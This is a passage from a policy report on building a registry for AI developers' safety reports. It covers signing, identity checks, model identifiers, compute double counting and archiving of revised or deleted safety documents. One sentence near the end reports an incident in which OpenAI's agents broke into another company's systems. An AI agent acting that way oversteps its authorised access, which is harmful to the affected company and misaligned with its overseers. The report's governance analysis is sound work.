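A digital signature protects a file's contents wherever the file is. Alder creates a pair of matching keys, keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to the registry. To sign the report on Alder-3, Alder's software computes a content hash, a short code that changes if any byte of the report changes. It then uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. Alder can save the signature in a separate file, so the method works for an ordinary PDF. The harvester uses the public key to check that the signature matches the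 report.

A valid signature proves that someone with access to the private key signed exactly this file. It is evidence of Alder's approval only if the registry has the right public key and Alder controls who can use the private one. To forge a signature, an attacker has to steal the private key or break into the machine that uses it. Alder can make forgery much harder by keeping the key in a hardware device that signs files without releasing the key, and by requiring signatures from two people.

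The registry needs its own copy of the public key. If the only copy were on Alder's website, someone who hijacked the site could replace the report, the signature and the key together, and the new signature would still pass the check.

If someone steals the private key, Alder asks the registry to stop accepting it and registers a new one. Older reports are harder to deal with because a thief can put any date on a forged signature, so the registry has to keep its own record of when it first received each report. It can then keep accepting reports that arrived before the theft and reject later ones signed with the stolen key. If Alder merely loses the key, its old signatures are still valid and it only needs a new key for future reports.

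The registry must also make sure that a request to replace a key comes from Alder. A signature from the old key isn't enough, since someone who stole the key could produce one too. Alder could sign the request with a separate recovery key that it keeps offline, or the registry's staff could confirm the request by phoning the people they dealt with when Alder joined.

### Credentials that name the company

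With an ordinary signature, the registry has to work out which company owns which key. With the verifiable Legal Entity Identifier (vLEI), outside issuers do this instead. The vLEI builds on the LEI, a 20-character code that identifies companies and other organisations, mainly in finance. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which oversees the LEI system, approves the issuers. An issuer checks a company and its representatives and gives the company a digital credential. People can also hold credentials for their roles at the company, such as chief executive. If Alder's chief executive signs a report, software can trace the signature to Alder, then to the issuer, and then to GLEIF.

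The vLEI therefore proves that a person with a particular role at a particular legal entity signed the file. To forge a filing, an attacker would have to steal that person's private key, or trick Alder or the issuer into granting a false credential. If the chief executive leaves, whoever issued the role credential revokes it, and software that checks the credential's status will reject new signatures made with it.

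The vLEI also makes it easier to recover from a stolen key. Each holder chooses the next key in advance, publishes a hash of it, and stores it apart from the current key. A thief with the current key can sign documents but can't switch the holder's identity to a new key, because that requires the next key. The real holder can make the switch and lock the thief out. If the thief has both keys, the holder needs the issuer's help to start again.

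A registry that covers a few dozen developers probably doesn't need the vLEI. Its staff can match keys to companies themselves, and asking every developer to obtain new credentials would put some off. The vLEI would be more useful if registries in several countries wanted to verify the same people, because they could all rely on one issuer's checks.

### Alder files its report

Suppose Alder has already joined the registry. The registry's staff have spoken to Alder's officers, recorded two administrators and confirmed its domain. They have also recorded the public keys of Alder's general counsel and head of safety, who must both sign every report. Alder would file its report on Alder-3 as follows.

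1. Alder's policy manager logs in to her own account with a password and a security key.
2. The registry looks up her permissions. She can add reports for Alder, but only an administrator can ask to change the company's domain or keys.
3. The general counsel and the head of safety read the final PDF and sign it.
4. Alder's web team puts the PDF and the two signatures on the company's site, and the policy manager enters their addresses in the registry.
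5. The registry confirms that the addresses are on Alder's domain. The harvester downloads the files and checks both signatures.
6. The registry publishes the entry, with the date and the checks that the report passed.

Signing makes corrections slower. Alder can no longer fix a compute figure just by saving a new file at the old address, because the old signatures won't match the new file. Both officers have to sign again. This is a nuisance when fixing a typo, but a company should want a second person to check changes to a published compute figure.

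The RAISE Act doesn't require developers to sign their reports, so a registry would have to accept unsigned ones and label them. An unsigned report on the developer's confirmed domain is still reasonable evidence that it comes from the developer, since readers would look for it there.

### A hijacked site, a former employee and an impostor

If an intruder breaks into Alder's web server and replaces the report with one that describes an alarming test result, the domain check still passes because the file is on Alder's site. But the signatures don't match, so the registry keeps showing the last good copy and alerts both administrators. The intruder might delete the signatures, hoping the registry will accept the report as unsigned, so once a developer has started signing, the registry should treat a missing signature as a failure. If Alder had never signed its reports, the registry would pick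 up the forgery on its next round and make it look more credible.

A former employee is harder to deal with because she already has a genuine login. Suppose the policy manager leaves on bad terms and nobody removes her from the registry. IATI only encourages admins to check their lists of users. EDGAR requires a check every year, but she might leave the day after one. Carter Ledyard & Milburn explains that the company then has a three-month grace period after the next due date. Her access could therefore last about fifteen months if no administrator noticed. Alder could avoid the delay by connecting the registry to its own staff login system, so that closing her work account would also end her access to the registry.

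Someone who can log in to the registry but can't sign reports could still point the entry of a developer such as Alder at an old report, whose signatures would still be genuine. The signed material should therefore include the model's name, the version and the date, so that the registry can detect the substitution. If one of Alder's two signers leaves, Alder has to withdraw that person's key the same day.

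The impostor might be a real company called Alder AI Research, with its own domain and keys but no connection to Alder. It could pass every technical check, just as PTG had a working EDGAR account. A vLEI would show that it was a different legal entity, but few readers would compare 20-character codes. The registry has to catch the impostor when it applies, by asking which models it has trained and comparing its details with those of known developers.

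The registry can also prevent a direct copy of the Avon fraud by letting only Alder add documents to Alder's entries. EDGAR can't have that rule because outsiders sometimes have to file documents about Avon. Nobody outside Alder needs to file Alder's safety report unless Alder has asked them to.

### Why a registry could vet developers by hand

The SEC received about 73,600 applications for EDGAR access in 2023, including 63,676 from new filers. If it spent a full day verifying each new filer, it would need about 255 people working full time for a year. An AI registry with thirty developers could spend two days on each, which would take one person sixty days, and most of that work would not recur.

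Staff should find evidence for themselves, because documents from an applicant prove little. In Britain, an investor invented a £154 million bid for the oil and gas company Touchstone Exploration, using false identities and documents forged with ChatGPT, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Suspect Takeover Bids* (2026). The investor also put on an American accent for a meeting with Touchstone's chief executive. A video call with whoever sent the application would therefore be a weak check. It would be safer to find the company in official records, call a number from an independent source and ask for an officer by name.

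The same staff could help developers that lose access. In 2023, 9,602 of the applications to the SEC, about one in eight, came from filers trying to get back into their accounts. An attacker can also pretend to be locked out, which may be easier than stealing a key. With thirty developers to cover, staff could phone both of a developer's administrators and wait a day or two before accepting a replacement key. New York's office could call the three contacts it already has for each large developer.

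If the registry expanded to the thousands of companies that adapt other developers' models, it could no longer afford to vet them by hand. It would then need outside issuers to do most of the checking, and the vLEI would be worth the extra trouble.

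## Identifying models and preventing double counting

Once a registry knows that a file comes from Alder, it has to work out which model the file describes and whether it already has the same information. A mistake could cause a report to be overlooked because another has a similar name, make one model look like two, or produce false totals. For example, anyone who added up the compute figures for Alder's three models would count the training of Alder-3 three times.

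### Four kinds of duplicate

The simplest duplicate is one file at two addresses. Alder might post its Alder-3 report on both its safety page and its product page. The registry needs only one copy, but it should record both addresses in case one stops working.

A developer can publish two reports on one model, such as a system card at release and a longer account of its cybersecurity tests a month later. The registry should keep both reports but count them as one model.

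One report can cover two products that share a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 9 June, covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are "two configurations" of one model with the same weights. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has those safeguards lifted, and only vetted partners can use it. If a registry created a separate model entry for each name, it would count one model twice. But a single entry that didn't mention the two products would hide an important difference. On cyber tasks such as writing exploits, Mythos 5 scores far above Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8 because its safeguards detect cyber requests and pass them to that model, which means that Fable 5 uses two models.

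Finally, a developer may have to file the same facts in several jurisdictions. For example, Alder would have to report a serious incident to both New York and California. If both states published anonymised totals, anyone who added them would count Alder's incident twice, and nobody outside government could correct the error. If Alder put the same incident number on both reports, officials could compare their lists and find the duplicate before publishing.

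### Codes for companies, documents and models

Company and product names change, so they are a poor way to detect duplicates. A persistent identifier, a code that always refers to the same thing, is more reliable.

The LEI, the 20-character code behind the signed credentials in the previous section, is the obvious choice for identifying companies. A company keeps its LEI when it changes its name or moves, and the public record can also show its parent company, which is useful because a developer may consist of several legal entities. Anthropic names Anthropic Ireland, Limited as the provider of its general-purpose models in the European Economic Area, so a European filing could carry a different company name and LEI from an American one. The registry should have one entry for the developer and list each legal entity under it.

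The registry should also keep the entries of developers that close or merge, or old reports will refer to codes that no longer match any entry. The Research Organization Registry (ROR), which gives codes to universities and other research bodies, keeps such entries. In December 2025 it had 120,445 records, including inactive and withdrawn ones (French, 2025, *ROR data release 2.0, plus ROR Annual Community Meeting*).

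The standard code for documents is the Digital Object Identifier (DOI), which academic publishers assign to articles. A central service looks up the code and sends the reader to the document's current address. If Alder moved its report, it would update the address registered for the DOI, and old citations would still work. A DOI therefore suits self-hosting well, but it doesn't guarantee that the file is unchanged.

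Models have no equivalent standard. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, gives each model a name and each revision a hash, but a closed model like Alder-3 has no page there. Developers that sell access to closed models each set their own rules for the names programmers use, and some names always point to the newest version. China's filing numbers identify services rather than models.

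Using a content hash of the weights as the identifier would show that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one model. But the hash changes when a developer converts the weights to a more compact number format, even without new training, and outsiders can't compute it for a closed model.

IATI's rule for aid projects would work better. Each project, which IATI calls an activity, has an identifier made up of the publisher's organisation code, a hyphen and the publisher's own code for the project. The publisher must not change the identifier once it has reported the project. If its organisation code changes, the publisher can keep using the old code as a prefix, as long as it lists that code as a previous identifier.

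Suppose the registry gives Alder the code D017. Alder could then number Alder-3 as D017-003, Alder-3 Pro as D017-004 and Alder-3 Code as D017-005. It wouldn't need the registry's permission for each number, so it could print a model's number in a report before anyone outside the company had heard of the model. The number should leave out the model's name because the name may change. If Alder sold the model to another company, the buyer would keep the number and the registry would record the new owner.

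### Recording how models are related

Identifiers become much more useful when the registry also records how the things they identify are related. Three relations cover most cases:

- "Derived from" means that the developer started from another model's weights. Alder-3 Pro and Alder-3 Code are both derived from Alder-3.
- "New version of" means that the developer presents something as the successor to an earlier model or report.
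- "Replaces" means that the earlier one is no longer current. Alder-3 Pro doesn't replace Alder-3 if Alder still offers both.

A new version is easy to confuse with a derived model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, again covers one model in two forms. The names suggest a new version of the June model, but readers can't tell from a version number whether the developer continued training the old weights or started again. The developer has to state which it did, because only a derived model shares its base model's training, and this affects any compute total.

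The registry should fill in the reverse of each link itself. If Alder records that Alder-3 Pro is derived from Alder-3, the entry for Alder-3 should list Alder-3 Pro without Alder having to edit it. Otherwise many links may run in only one direction, as they do between clinical trial registries. *Prevalence of clinical trial status discrepancies* (Fleminger and Goldacre, 2018) found 11,988 trials that were in both the American and the European Union registers. The American register gave the matching European number for 66.8 per cent of them, but the European register gave the American number for only 24.3 per cent.

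### Finding duplicates that nobody has declared

Some developers will leave out identifiers or get them wrong, so the registry also needs a way to find duplicates. Clinical trials offer the best evidence on how hard this is. Researchers may enter a trial in several registers if it runs in several countries, and the World Health Organization (WHO) runs a portal that combines the registers' records.

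Van Valkenhoef, Loane and Zarin (2016), in *Previously unidentified duplicate registrations of clinical trials*, downloaded all 285,177 records from the portal in April 2015. They first linked records using the other registration numbers that sponsors had listed, which left 271,280 apparently separate trials. To find hidden duplicates, they tested several fields on known duplicate pairs, and the title worked best. They then scored the similarity of titles from 0 to 1, giving rare words more weight. About 474,000 of the 41 billion possible pairs scored above 0.5.

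One of the researchers then compared a random sample of 434 unlinked pairs with scores above 0.7. The team estimated from this sample that the portal had missed about 45 per cent of all duplicates and that the true number of trials was nearer 258,000. The estimate depends largely on one person's judgement of fairly brief records. He counted doubtful pairs as separate trials, though, so the 45 per cent figure may be too low.

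Even among the sampled pairs with titles scoring above 0.9, only 43 per cent were duplicates. Two almost identical titles could describe different trials, one testing a drug on people who had eaten and the other on people who were fasting. Similar titles are therefore a good reason to compare two records, but weak grounds for merging them. *Hidden duplicates*, a study of Indian trials in the American register, also found that the title was the best single field for finding matches.

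Namiot, Smirnovová and colleagues (2023), in *The international clinical trials registry platform (ICTRP)*, estimated that 0.5 per cent of trials registered between 1990 and 2020 were hidden duplicates, against about 5 per cent in the earlier study, and thought that the problem was shrinking. But their search began with records that shared a secondary registration number, so it would have missed trials whose sponsors hadn't listed one, which makes the two results hard to compare. BioMed Central's *Record duplication* (2016) said that looking for hidden duplicates "seems like a never ending task".

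A registry of AI reports could check each new file in this order:

1. Compute the file's content hash and compare it with the hashes of all stored files. If one matches, keep a single copy and record both addresses.
2. If the hash is new, compare the identifiers. The same document identifier means a new version of a known report. A new document identifier with a known model identifier means another report on that model.
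3. If the identifiers are missing, compare the developer, title, model names and date with those in existing entries. Send close matches to a person without merging anything.
4. Have that person read both files, record a decision with the reason, and ask the developer if it is still unclear.

Anthropic's June report would need all four steps. An earlier copy of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) is at a different address, with the same title and cover date. Its list of changes stops at 11 June, and its summary calls the model's alignment risk "low". The later copy lists further corrections from 25 June, one of which changed "low" to "very low" to match the body of the report. The two files have different hashes, and their covers carry no document number. Software that compared titles and dates would match them as the same document, but a person who read the list of changes would see that one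 corrects the other.

Copies on other sites also make documents harder to identify. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, a web version on an outside site, appears to reproduce the text from before the June 25 corrections. A web page and a PDF have different hashes even if their wording is identical. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* lists the address of Anthropic's landing page, which redirects to the PDF, and Bike4Mind keeps a private copy of the file. A registry should accept only the addresses the developer has registered and treat documents found anywhere else as possible copies.

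Different reports can also have similar titles. The titles of the June and September cards differ by only four characters out of 49, so they are about 92 per cent alike. Namiot and colleagues used a cut-off of 80 per cent, along with other tests. Software that applied this cut-off to titles alone would treat the two cards as duplicates, although they cover different models. The cover dates, almost three months apart, would help a person to distinguish them.

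Staff could also do this work by hand. If thirty developers had ten reports each, there would be 1,350 pairs of reports from the same developer. At one minute per pair, one person could compare them all in less than three working days.

When the reviewer is unsure, the registry should leave the entries separate, because a wrong merger could make a safety report disappear from the search results, which is worse than the nuisance of a duplicate. *Same, same, but different* (Premji and Cooper, 2025) describes a seven-step method for removing duplicate trial records, designed partly to avoid deleting records by mistake. A registry can avoid that risk by linking duplicates without deleting either one, so that staff can undo a bad decision.

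### Money that two organisations report

Totals from a registry can count the same money twice even when the registry has no duplicate entries. If a government gives a charity £10 million, both may publish the payment under the International Aid Transparency Initiative (IATI), the government as an outgoing payment and the charity as an incoming one. Both records are correct, but someone who adds them gets £20 million. Counting only outgoing payments doesn't solve the problem. If the charity passes £4 million to a local partner, outgoing payments come to £14 million, although the government gave only £10 million.

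IATI addresses double counting by linking records. Under guidance from Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, the receiving organisation publishes a record of its own project and reports the incoming money with the identifier of the funder's project. Software can then follow the money from one project to the next and count it once. IATI's *Related Data* recommends these links but doesn't require them, so the method fails wherever a publisher leaves them out.

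People who use the data have had to do some of this work themselves. *Findings*, from a project that built software for importing IATI data and tested it with fifteen donors, reports that a person first had to interpret each donor's data before financial data could be imported automatically. Publish What You Fund's *SQL Methodology* (2022) describes how to combine IATI data with the OECD's aid database. The user looks for the organisations with the most double counting, finds the different versions of each organisation's name, and marks the repeated projects for removal. An organisation identifier in both databases would make the names much easier to find.

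### Compute that several models share

Readers can also double count training compute when models share a base, because the RAISE Act counts the original training run in each model's total. Adding the totals for Alder-3 Pro (3.5×10^26 operations) and Alder-3 Code (3.2×10^26) gives 6.7×10^26, but Alder used only 3.7×10^26 because it trained the base model once. Including the 3×10^26 for the base model, Alder-3, raises the sum to 9.7×10^26, more than two and a half times the actual amount.

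Separate fields for the base model's identifier, the base compute and the added compute prevent double counting. The table gives all compute figures in units of 10^26 operations.

| | Alder-3 | Alder-3 Pro | Alder-3 Code | Sum of the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model identifier | D017-003 | D017-004 | D017-005 | |
| Base model | None | D017-003 | D017-003 | |
| Base compute | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | Meaningless |
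| Added compute | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3.7 |
| Total compute | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 9.7, which is wrong |

To find how much compute Alder used on these models, a program sums the added compute, counting each model identifier once. It also needs each model's total compute to apply the legal threshold. The added compute for Alder-3 Code is a fifth of 10^26, so a reader who saw only that figure would think the model was well below the threshold.

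The method works only if the base model has its own entry. If Alder had never released Alder-3 and had registered only the two derived models, the registry would count only their added compute, 0.7×10^26, and omit the largest training run. An unreleased base model therefore needs an identifier and a compute figure as soon as the developer releases a model derived from it, even if the base model has no safety report.

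The base compute repeats the figure in the Alder-3 entry, which helps the registry catch inconsistencies. If Alder corrected that entry to 3.1×10^26 but forgot the others, the registry would notice that the entries for Alder-3 Pro and Alder-3 Code still gave 3.0×10^26 as the base, and could ask Alder which figure was right.

The same fields work when one company builds on another's model. Suppose Alder published the weights of Alder-3, and another fictional developer, Beech, trained them further using 0.1×10^26 operations. Beech would enter D017-003 as its base model, much as a charity gives the identifier of the government project that paid for its work. Beech might not know how much compute Alder used, so the registry could copy the figure from Alder's entry. The four models together would have used 3.8×10^26 operations.

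A developer can also merge two models by combining their weights, so the base model field must accept more than one identifier. If Alder merged Alder-3 Pro and Alder-3 Code without further training, adding the parents' totals would again give 6.7×10^26. The program should instead follow the links back to Alder-3 and count its compute once, which gives 3.7×10^26.

A developer that wants to keep the amounts secret, as the RAISE Act allows, could still name the base model. Readers would then know that two totals overlapped, though not by how much.

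### Linking registries in different countries

If New York, the EU and other governments each publish their own list of developers or models, they will probably use different identification numbers for the same developer or model. Carbon markets already have this problem. A carbon credit usually stands for a tonne of greenhouse gas that a project has avoided or removed, and a project could try to sell the same tonne through two programmes. Climate Action Data Trust (2024) counted around fifty voluntary standards for credits and listed double counting between programmes among the risks. Under the Paris Agreement's rules for trading between countries, national registries don't have to be able to connect to one another, according to *Establishment of registries or other digital infrastructure* (2026).

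The World Bank, the Singapore government and IETA, a trade association for emissions trading, set up the Climate Action Data Trust in 2022 to link these registries. Each registry keeps its original records, and the Trust helps it match its fields to a common data model. A copy of the data, which the Trust calls a digital twin, then appears on a shared public platform. According to IETA's *How the Climate Action Data Trust might help* (2024), participation is voluntary and the Trust doesn't review the quality of credits. The Trust's data dictionary (CAD Trust, 2023) gives every project an identifier for use across the platform, in addition to its home registry's number.

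The Trust also leaves it to others to look for double counting. Its representative told S&P Global (2023) that the platform would accurately reflect what the registries held, and that rating agencies, campaigners or journalists could then check for double counting. The World Bank's page, *Climate Action Data (CAD) Trust*, likewise says that linking the registries will make it possible to identify the risks. Both sources describe the platform's purpose, but neither reports how many double-counted credits anyone has found.

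The Straits Times' *Singapore-backed platform CAD Trust boosts transparency* reports that the platform covers 85 per cent of the carbon credit market and that its dashboard has had 730,000 visits since December 2023. But one investment adviser told the newspaper that the Trust needed more national registries, and its long-term funding was unsettled. Work on standards also continued after the common data model was introduced. S&P Global's *Carbon Data Open Protocol CDOP Coalition Unveils Open Source Data Model* (2025) reports that a separate coalition launched another open model for carbon data in September 2025, partly to support the Trust.

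An AI registry could add a shared identifier and keep local numbers, as the Trust does. The entry for D017-003 would list any numbers New York, the EU or China had given to Alder-3 or to services that use it. Officials could put the same identifier on confidential filings, so two regulators could confirm they were discussing the same model without publishing anything. But the registry should assign someone to check for duplicates, because outsiders may never do it.

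Linked records will sometimes disagree. Of the trials in both registers that Fleminger and Goldacre could compare, 16.2 per cent were listed as complete in one and still running in the other, mostly, it seems likely, because the European entry was out of date. *Three levels of discrepancies in the records of trial sites in India* found that even national records under the same European trial number could differ on whether the trial had sites in India, with no basis for deciding which was right. If Alder gave two regulators different release dates for Alder-3, the registry should show both with their sources. Fleminger and Goldacre recommended that registries ask for an explanation of such differences and say publicly if they don't get one, which would also work for a registry of AI developers.

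### When a changed model needs a new identifier

ClinicalTrials.gov, the American trial register, has a useful rule for a similar question: whether following patients after a trial's planned end counts as a new trial. Van Valkenhoef and colleagues explain that this extension is part of the same trial if the original plan included it. If the researchers set it up afterwards under a new plan, it counts as a new trial.

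The simplest way to distinguish one AI model from another is by further training. Everything a developer does to a model's weights before first releasing the model, or using it as the base for another, counts as part of that model. If the developer trains the weights again after that and releases the result, the new model needs its own identifier and a link to the old one. A merger of two models also needs a new identifier, because it has two bases.

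A change that involves no training, such as new safeguards, new standing instructions or a more compact number format, would create a new configuration of the same model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would share one model identifier but each have their own configuration code. A change to safeguards can greatly alter what users can do, so a safety report should state which configuration each test used. Anthropic says its June card does this throughout.

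The rule sets no minimum amount of training, whereas McKernon and colleagues suggested a 20 per cent margin for full entries. A new identifier shouldn't by itself oblige the developer to write a new safety report, because Alder would then have a reason to pass off a new model as a minor update. In New York, whether a new report is required depends on the developer's own test for a substantial modification. A developer that retrains a model every week would generate many identifiers, but the registry could group them on one page.

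Alder should assign the identifiers, since it knows when it has trained a model further and outsiders usually don't. The registry should write the rule, settle disputes, and publish its reasons when it overrules a developer. To discourage unreported changes, it could ask Alder to submit a content hash of the weights with each new identifier. The hash wouldn't reveal the weights, but an auditor with access to Alder's systems could later recompute it to check whether the model in use was still the one Alder had registered.

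## Keeping earlier versions and archived copies

A registry can link a corrected report to the one it replaces only if somebody still has the earlier file. When developers host their own reports, an unannounced edit or a lost page can leave nobody with a copy of the original. Readers then can't see, for example, the Alder-3 report as it stood when Alder released the model.

### Safety documents that changed, vanished or came late

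OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 with a technical paper that said "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model". Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5—but ‘Orion’s’ capabilities already lag competitors*, reported that the company deleted the line hours later "for reasons unclear". The line could have affected what OpenAI owed the public, because leading developers had agreed in July 2023, according to Today Headline's *Elon Musk's xAI's newest model, Grok 4* (a reprint of a Fortune article), to publish reports on major releases more powerful than the best models of the day. Readers could still compare the two versions because Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, a newsletter article, pointed them to the original.

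In March 2025 the Midas Project, an advocacy group that monitors AI companies, noticed that Anthropic had removed its 2023 commitments to the Biden administration from its website. Jack Clark, a co-founder, replied that the company still intended to honour them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Anthropic now has a page on how it is meeting its voluntary commitments, grouped by theme because the frameworks overlap. The page gives 23 July 2026 as the date of its last update, but the date doesn't show what changed.

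Even when a company announces a revision, readers need the old text to see what the company removed. In April 2025, OpenAI announced a new version of its Preparedness Framework, its rules for catastrophic risks. Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised its clearer risk categories. But Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the new version no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, and accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments".

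Anthropic keeps past versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy on its website and describes the major changes, but these descriptions can be incomplete. In the 2023 version, Anthropic promised to define a safety level called ASL-4 by the time any model reached the level below it, ASL-3. When Claude Opus 4 reached ASL-3 in May 2025, the policy had no public definition of ASL-4, and the main version history didn't explicitly mention that Anthropic had removed the promise. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and said an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Outsiders could debate the change only because they had the full text of both versions.

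The policy's third version, in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause development if Anthropic couldn't meet its own safety thresholds. Gallagher reports the company's reasons in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it put Anthropic under great pressure to conclude that its models lacked dangerous capabilities. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, said the company couldn't bind itself while competitors were "blazing ahead".

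Anthropic also published a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its voluntary policy, just before California's SB 53 took effect. Gallagher considers the framework much thinner than the voluntary policy. The legal duty to publish and justify material changes probably covers only the framework, so an archive should keep both documents to avoid missing changes to the voluntary policy's more detailed promises.

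Late reports are a related problem. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and didn't answer Fortune's questions about whether one existed. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities but gave no details. xAI published a model card that August. Gallagher reports that xAI published a draft of its safety framework, made up largely of placeholders, in February 2025 and a fuller version in August, six months after the deadline.

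Google updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3 on 12 February 2026. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, against 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations therefore applied, then added that Google had done further tests before launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, which would make the card seven days late. The scores and the timing make this inference plausible but don't prove it.

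The best count of late safety reports covers Chinese developers. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. It could match published safety results to 31 of them. Nine of those had results at or before launch, and the other 22, or 71 per cent, had results only afterwards. The review doesn't give comparable figures for American developers.

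A year after a model's release, readers can't tell by looking at a report whether it was late. The registry should therefore show the date it received the report next to the model's release date, rather than rely on the date on the report's cover.

### The people who watch for changes

The Midas Project runs a dashboard called Watchtower, where it publishes the changes and violations it finds. METR, a research non-profit, keeps a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which gives the dates when companies' frameworks were published and revised. Open Terms Archive's software has checked 56 documents from 12 generative AI services twice a day since 11 November 2025, though these are mainly terms and policies for users. Some of this work depends on very few people. Zach Stein-Perlman, for example, ran two other trackers, AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims Analysis, on his own.

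Automatic trackers also raise false alarms. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that records changes to companies' policy pages, copied the web page for OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework on 2 September 2026 and again on 4 September. The copies had different content hashes, but the framework was the same, and the main difference was in the list of related articles at the bottom of the page. ConductAtlas reported in its summary that OpenAI had removed a link to an article about the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. The newer copy, on the same ConductAtlas page, still includes that link, one place lower. A newer article had pushed the oldest one off the list.

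ConductAtlas drew a stronger conclusion about the GPT-5.5 system card, reporting that an update had removed links to two earlier publications and that OpenAI's page now gave less prominence to past security incidents. It withdrew the record five weeks later. ConductAtlas' *Change record · Artifact of a Superseded Extractor* (2026) explains that improved software had found the same text in both copies. The copies differed only in typographic details or "page furniture", such as menus and lists of related articles.

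A registry can avoid most of these false alarms by hashing the report itself, preferably a PDF, and not the web page around it. If the hash changes, software should compare the text of the two files, and a person should read the differences before the registry tells anyone that a company has altered its safety report. A mistaken accusation would be unfair to the developer and make people less likely to believe later accusations.

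### How quickly web pages disappear

Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) took a random sample of 999,989 pages that a web archive had collected between 2013 and 2023. In October 2023 its researchers tried to open each page and counted it as lost if the server returned one of several error codes or no valid response. They found that 8 per cent of the pages from 2023 were lost, 22 per cent of those from 2021 and 38 per cent of those from 2013.

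About a quarter of the pages in Pew's sample were inaccessible. DSHR's Blog (2024) quotes Pew's finding that 16 per cent had disappeared from sites that still worked and 9 per cent had disappeared along with the whole site. A large developer is more likely to lose a page in a redesign than to lose its entire website, but for a start-up that runs out of money, losing the whole site is the greater risk.

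The Internet Archive, a non-profit that has copied web pages since 1996, checked how many dead links its Wayback Machine could still supply copies for. Its *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) gives these figures as shares of all the addresses in each sample.

| Sample | Dead | Dead, but in the Wayback Machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million general pages from 2013–2023, from Pew | 27% | 13% |
| 5.4 million addresses from Pew, including news sites, government sites and Wikipedia references | 26% | 16% |
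| 88,000 outside links from New York Times pages of 2013 | 40% | 38% |
| 27.3 million addresses from 1996–2021, from Old Dominion University | 65% | 65% |

The last two rows overstate the archive's coverage. Old Dominion's researchers drew their sample from the Wayback Machine's own index, so the archive was bound to have every page. The newspaper links came from articles the archive had already saved, and it was more likely to have saved the pages those articles linked to. In the first row, which is the fairest test, the archive had about half of the dead pages, but only 38 per cent of those from 2013. Its results for recent years are better partly because it happens to have added data from the same collection that Pew sampled.

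Studies of academic references show that pages change more often than they vanish. Social Science Space (2015) describes a study that tested more than a million links from 3.5 million scholarly articles to ordinary web pages, such as blogs and project sites. For articles from 2012, 13 to 22 per cent of the links were dead, depending on the collection. The same researchers reported on an LSE blog that 75 per cent of the content cited in 2012 papers had changed by August 2015. Some of those changes may have been as trivial as a change to OpenAI's list of related articles, but checking only for dead links would still miss most of the problem.

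AI developers can probably maintain their safety reports better than the average site maintains its pages, so the rates above don't predict how many reports will disappear, but they are still a reason to keep copies.

### What the law requires developers to keep

Neither New York's RAISE Act nor California's SB 53 expressly requires a developer to keep a superseded report or framework online. Both have a five-year retention rule, but it covers only redacted information, which the public can't read. If Alder blacks out part of its report on Alder-3, it must keep the hidden information for five years. If the report has no redactions, Alder can take the old version down once it has published a new one.

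A large developer that revises its framework doesn't have to keep the old version available alongside the new one and its justification, so a reader could see the company's reasons for a change but not the original wording.

The EU's code of practice goes further for technical documentation. Under its transparency chapter, signatories agree to keep previous versions until ten years after the model goes on the market. But the documentation is for regulators and companies that build on the model, so it won't help a member of the public compare two versions of a safety report.

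New York's DIGIT office could ask developers to keep every version on the index page described earlier. That would cost them almost nothing, but the developers would still hold the only copies, and they might have a reason to delete them.

### What IATI keeps, and for how long

IATI's system computes a hash of every registered file. Other programs can compare this hash with the last one they retrieved and download only the files that have changed. When a new version arrives, the Datastore keeps the old data searchable until the new data is ready. It used to remove the old data first, so a publisher's records could be missing for hours.

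The harvester's cached copies keep data available to readers during temporary server outages, which is the purpose given in IATI's *Bulk Data Service*. IATI keeps a copy for up to 72 hours after the original stops responding, which is enough time to repair most servers.

To withdraw a file, a publisher has to delete it from its own server and also delete the dataset from its IATI account or make it private. If the publisher only deletes the file from its server, IATI's tools may treat the missing file as an outage and keep showing the old data. IATI's *Data Removal* says the Validator then drops the data within two hours, and the Datastore, the Dashboard and the search site d-portal do so within 24 hours. The publisher has to contact the owners of any outside tools itself. Under IATI's older guidance, *Data removal*, a file that was unreachable but still marked as public stayed in the tools,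 with no stated time limit.

The rules would affect Alder's report in three different ways:

- If Alder's server fails at noon on Monday and recovers on Wednesday, readers can use the cached copy and may not notice.
- If Alder takes the report down at noon on Monday without telling the registry, the copy lasts until about noon on Thursday.
- If Alder replaces the report with an edited one, the harvester collects the new file within a day and the new copy takes the place of the old one.

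The cache therefore does not protect against a silent edit. It also keeps a deleted report for only three days, but a researcher might want it years later.

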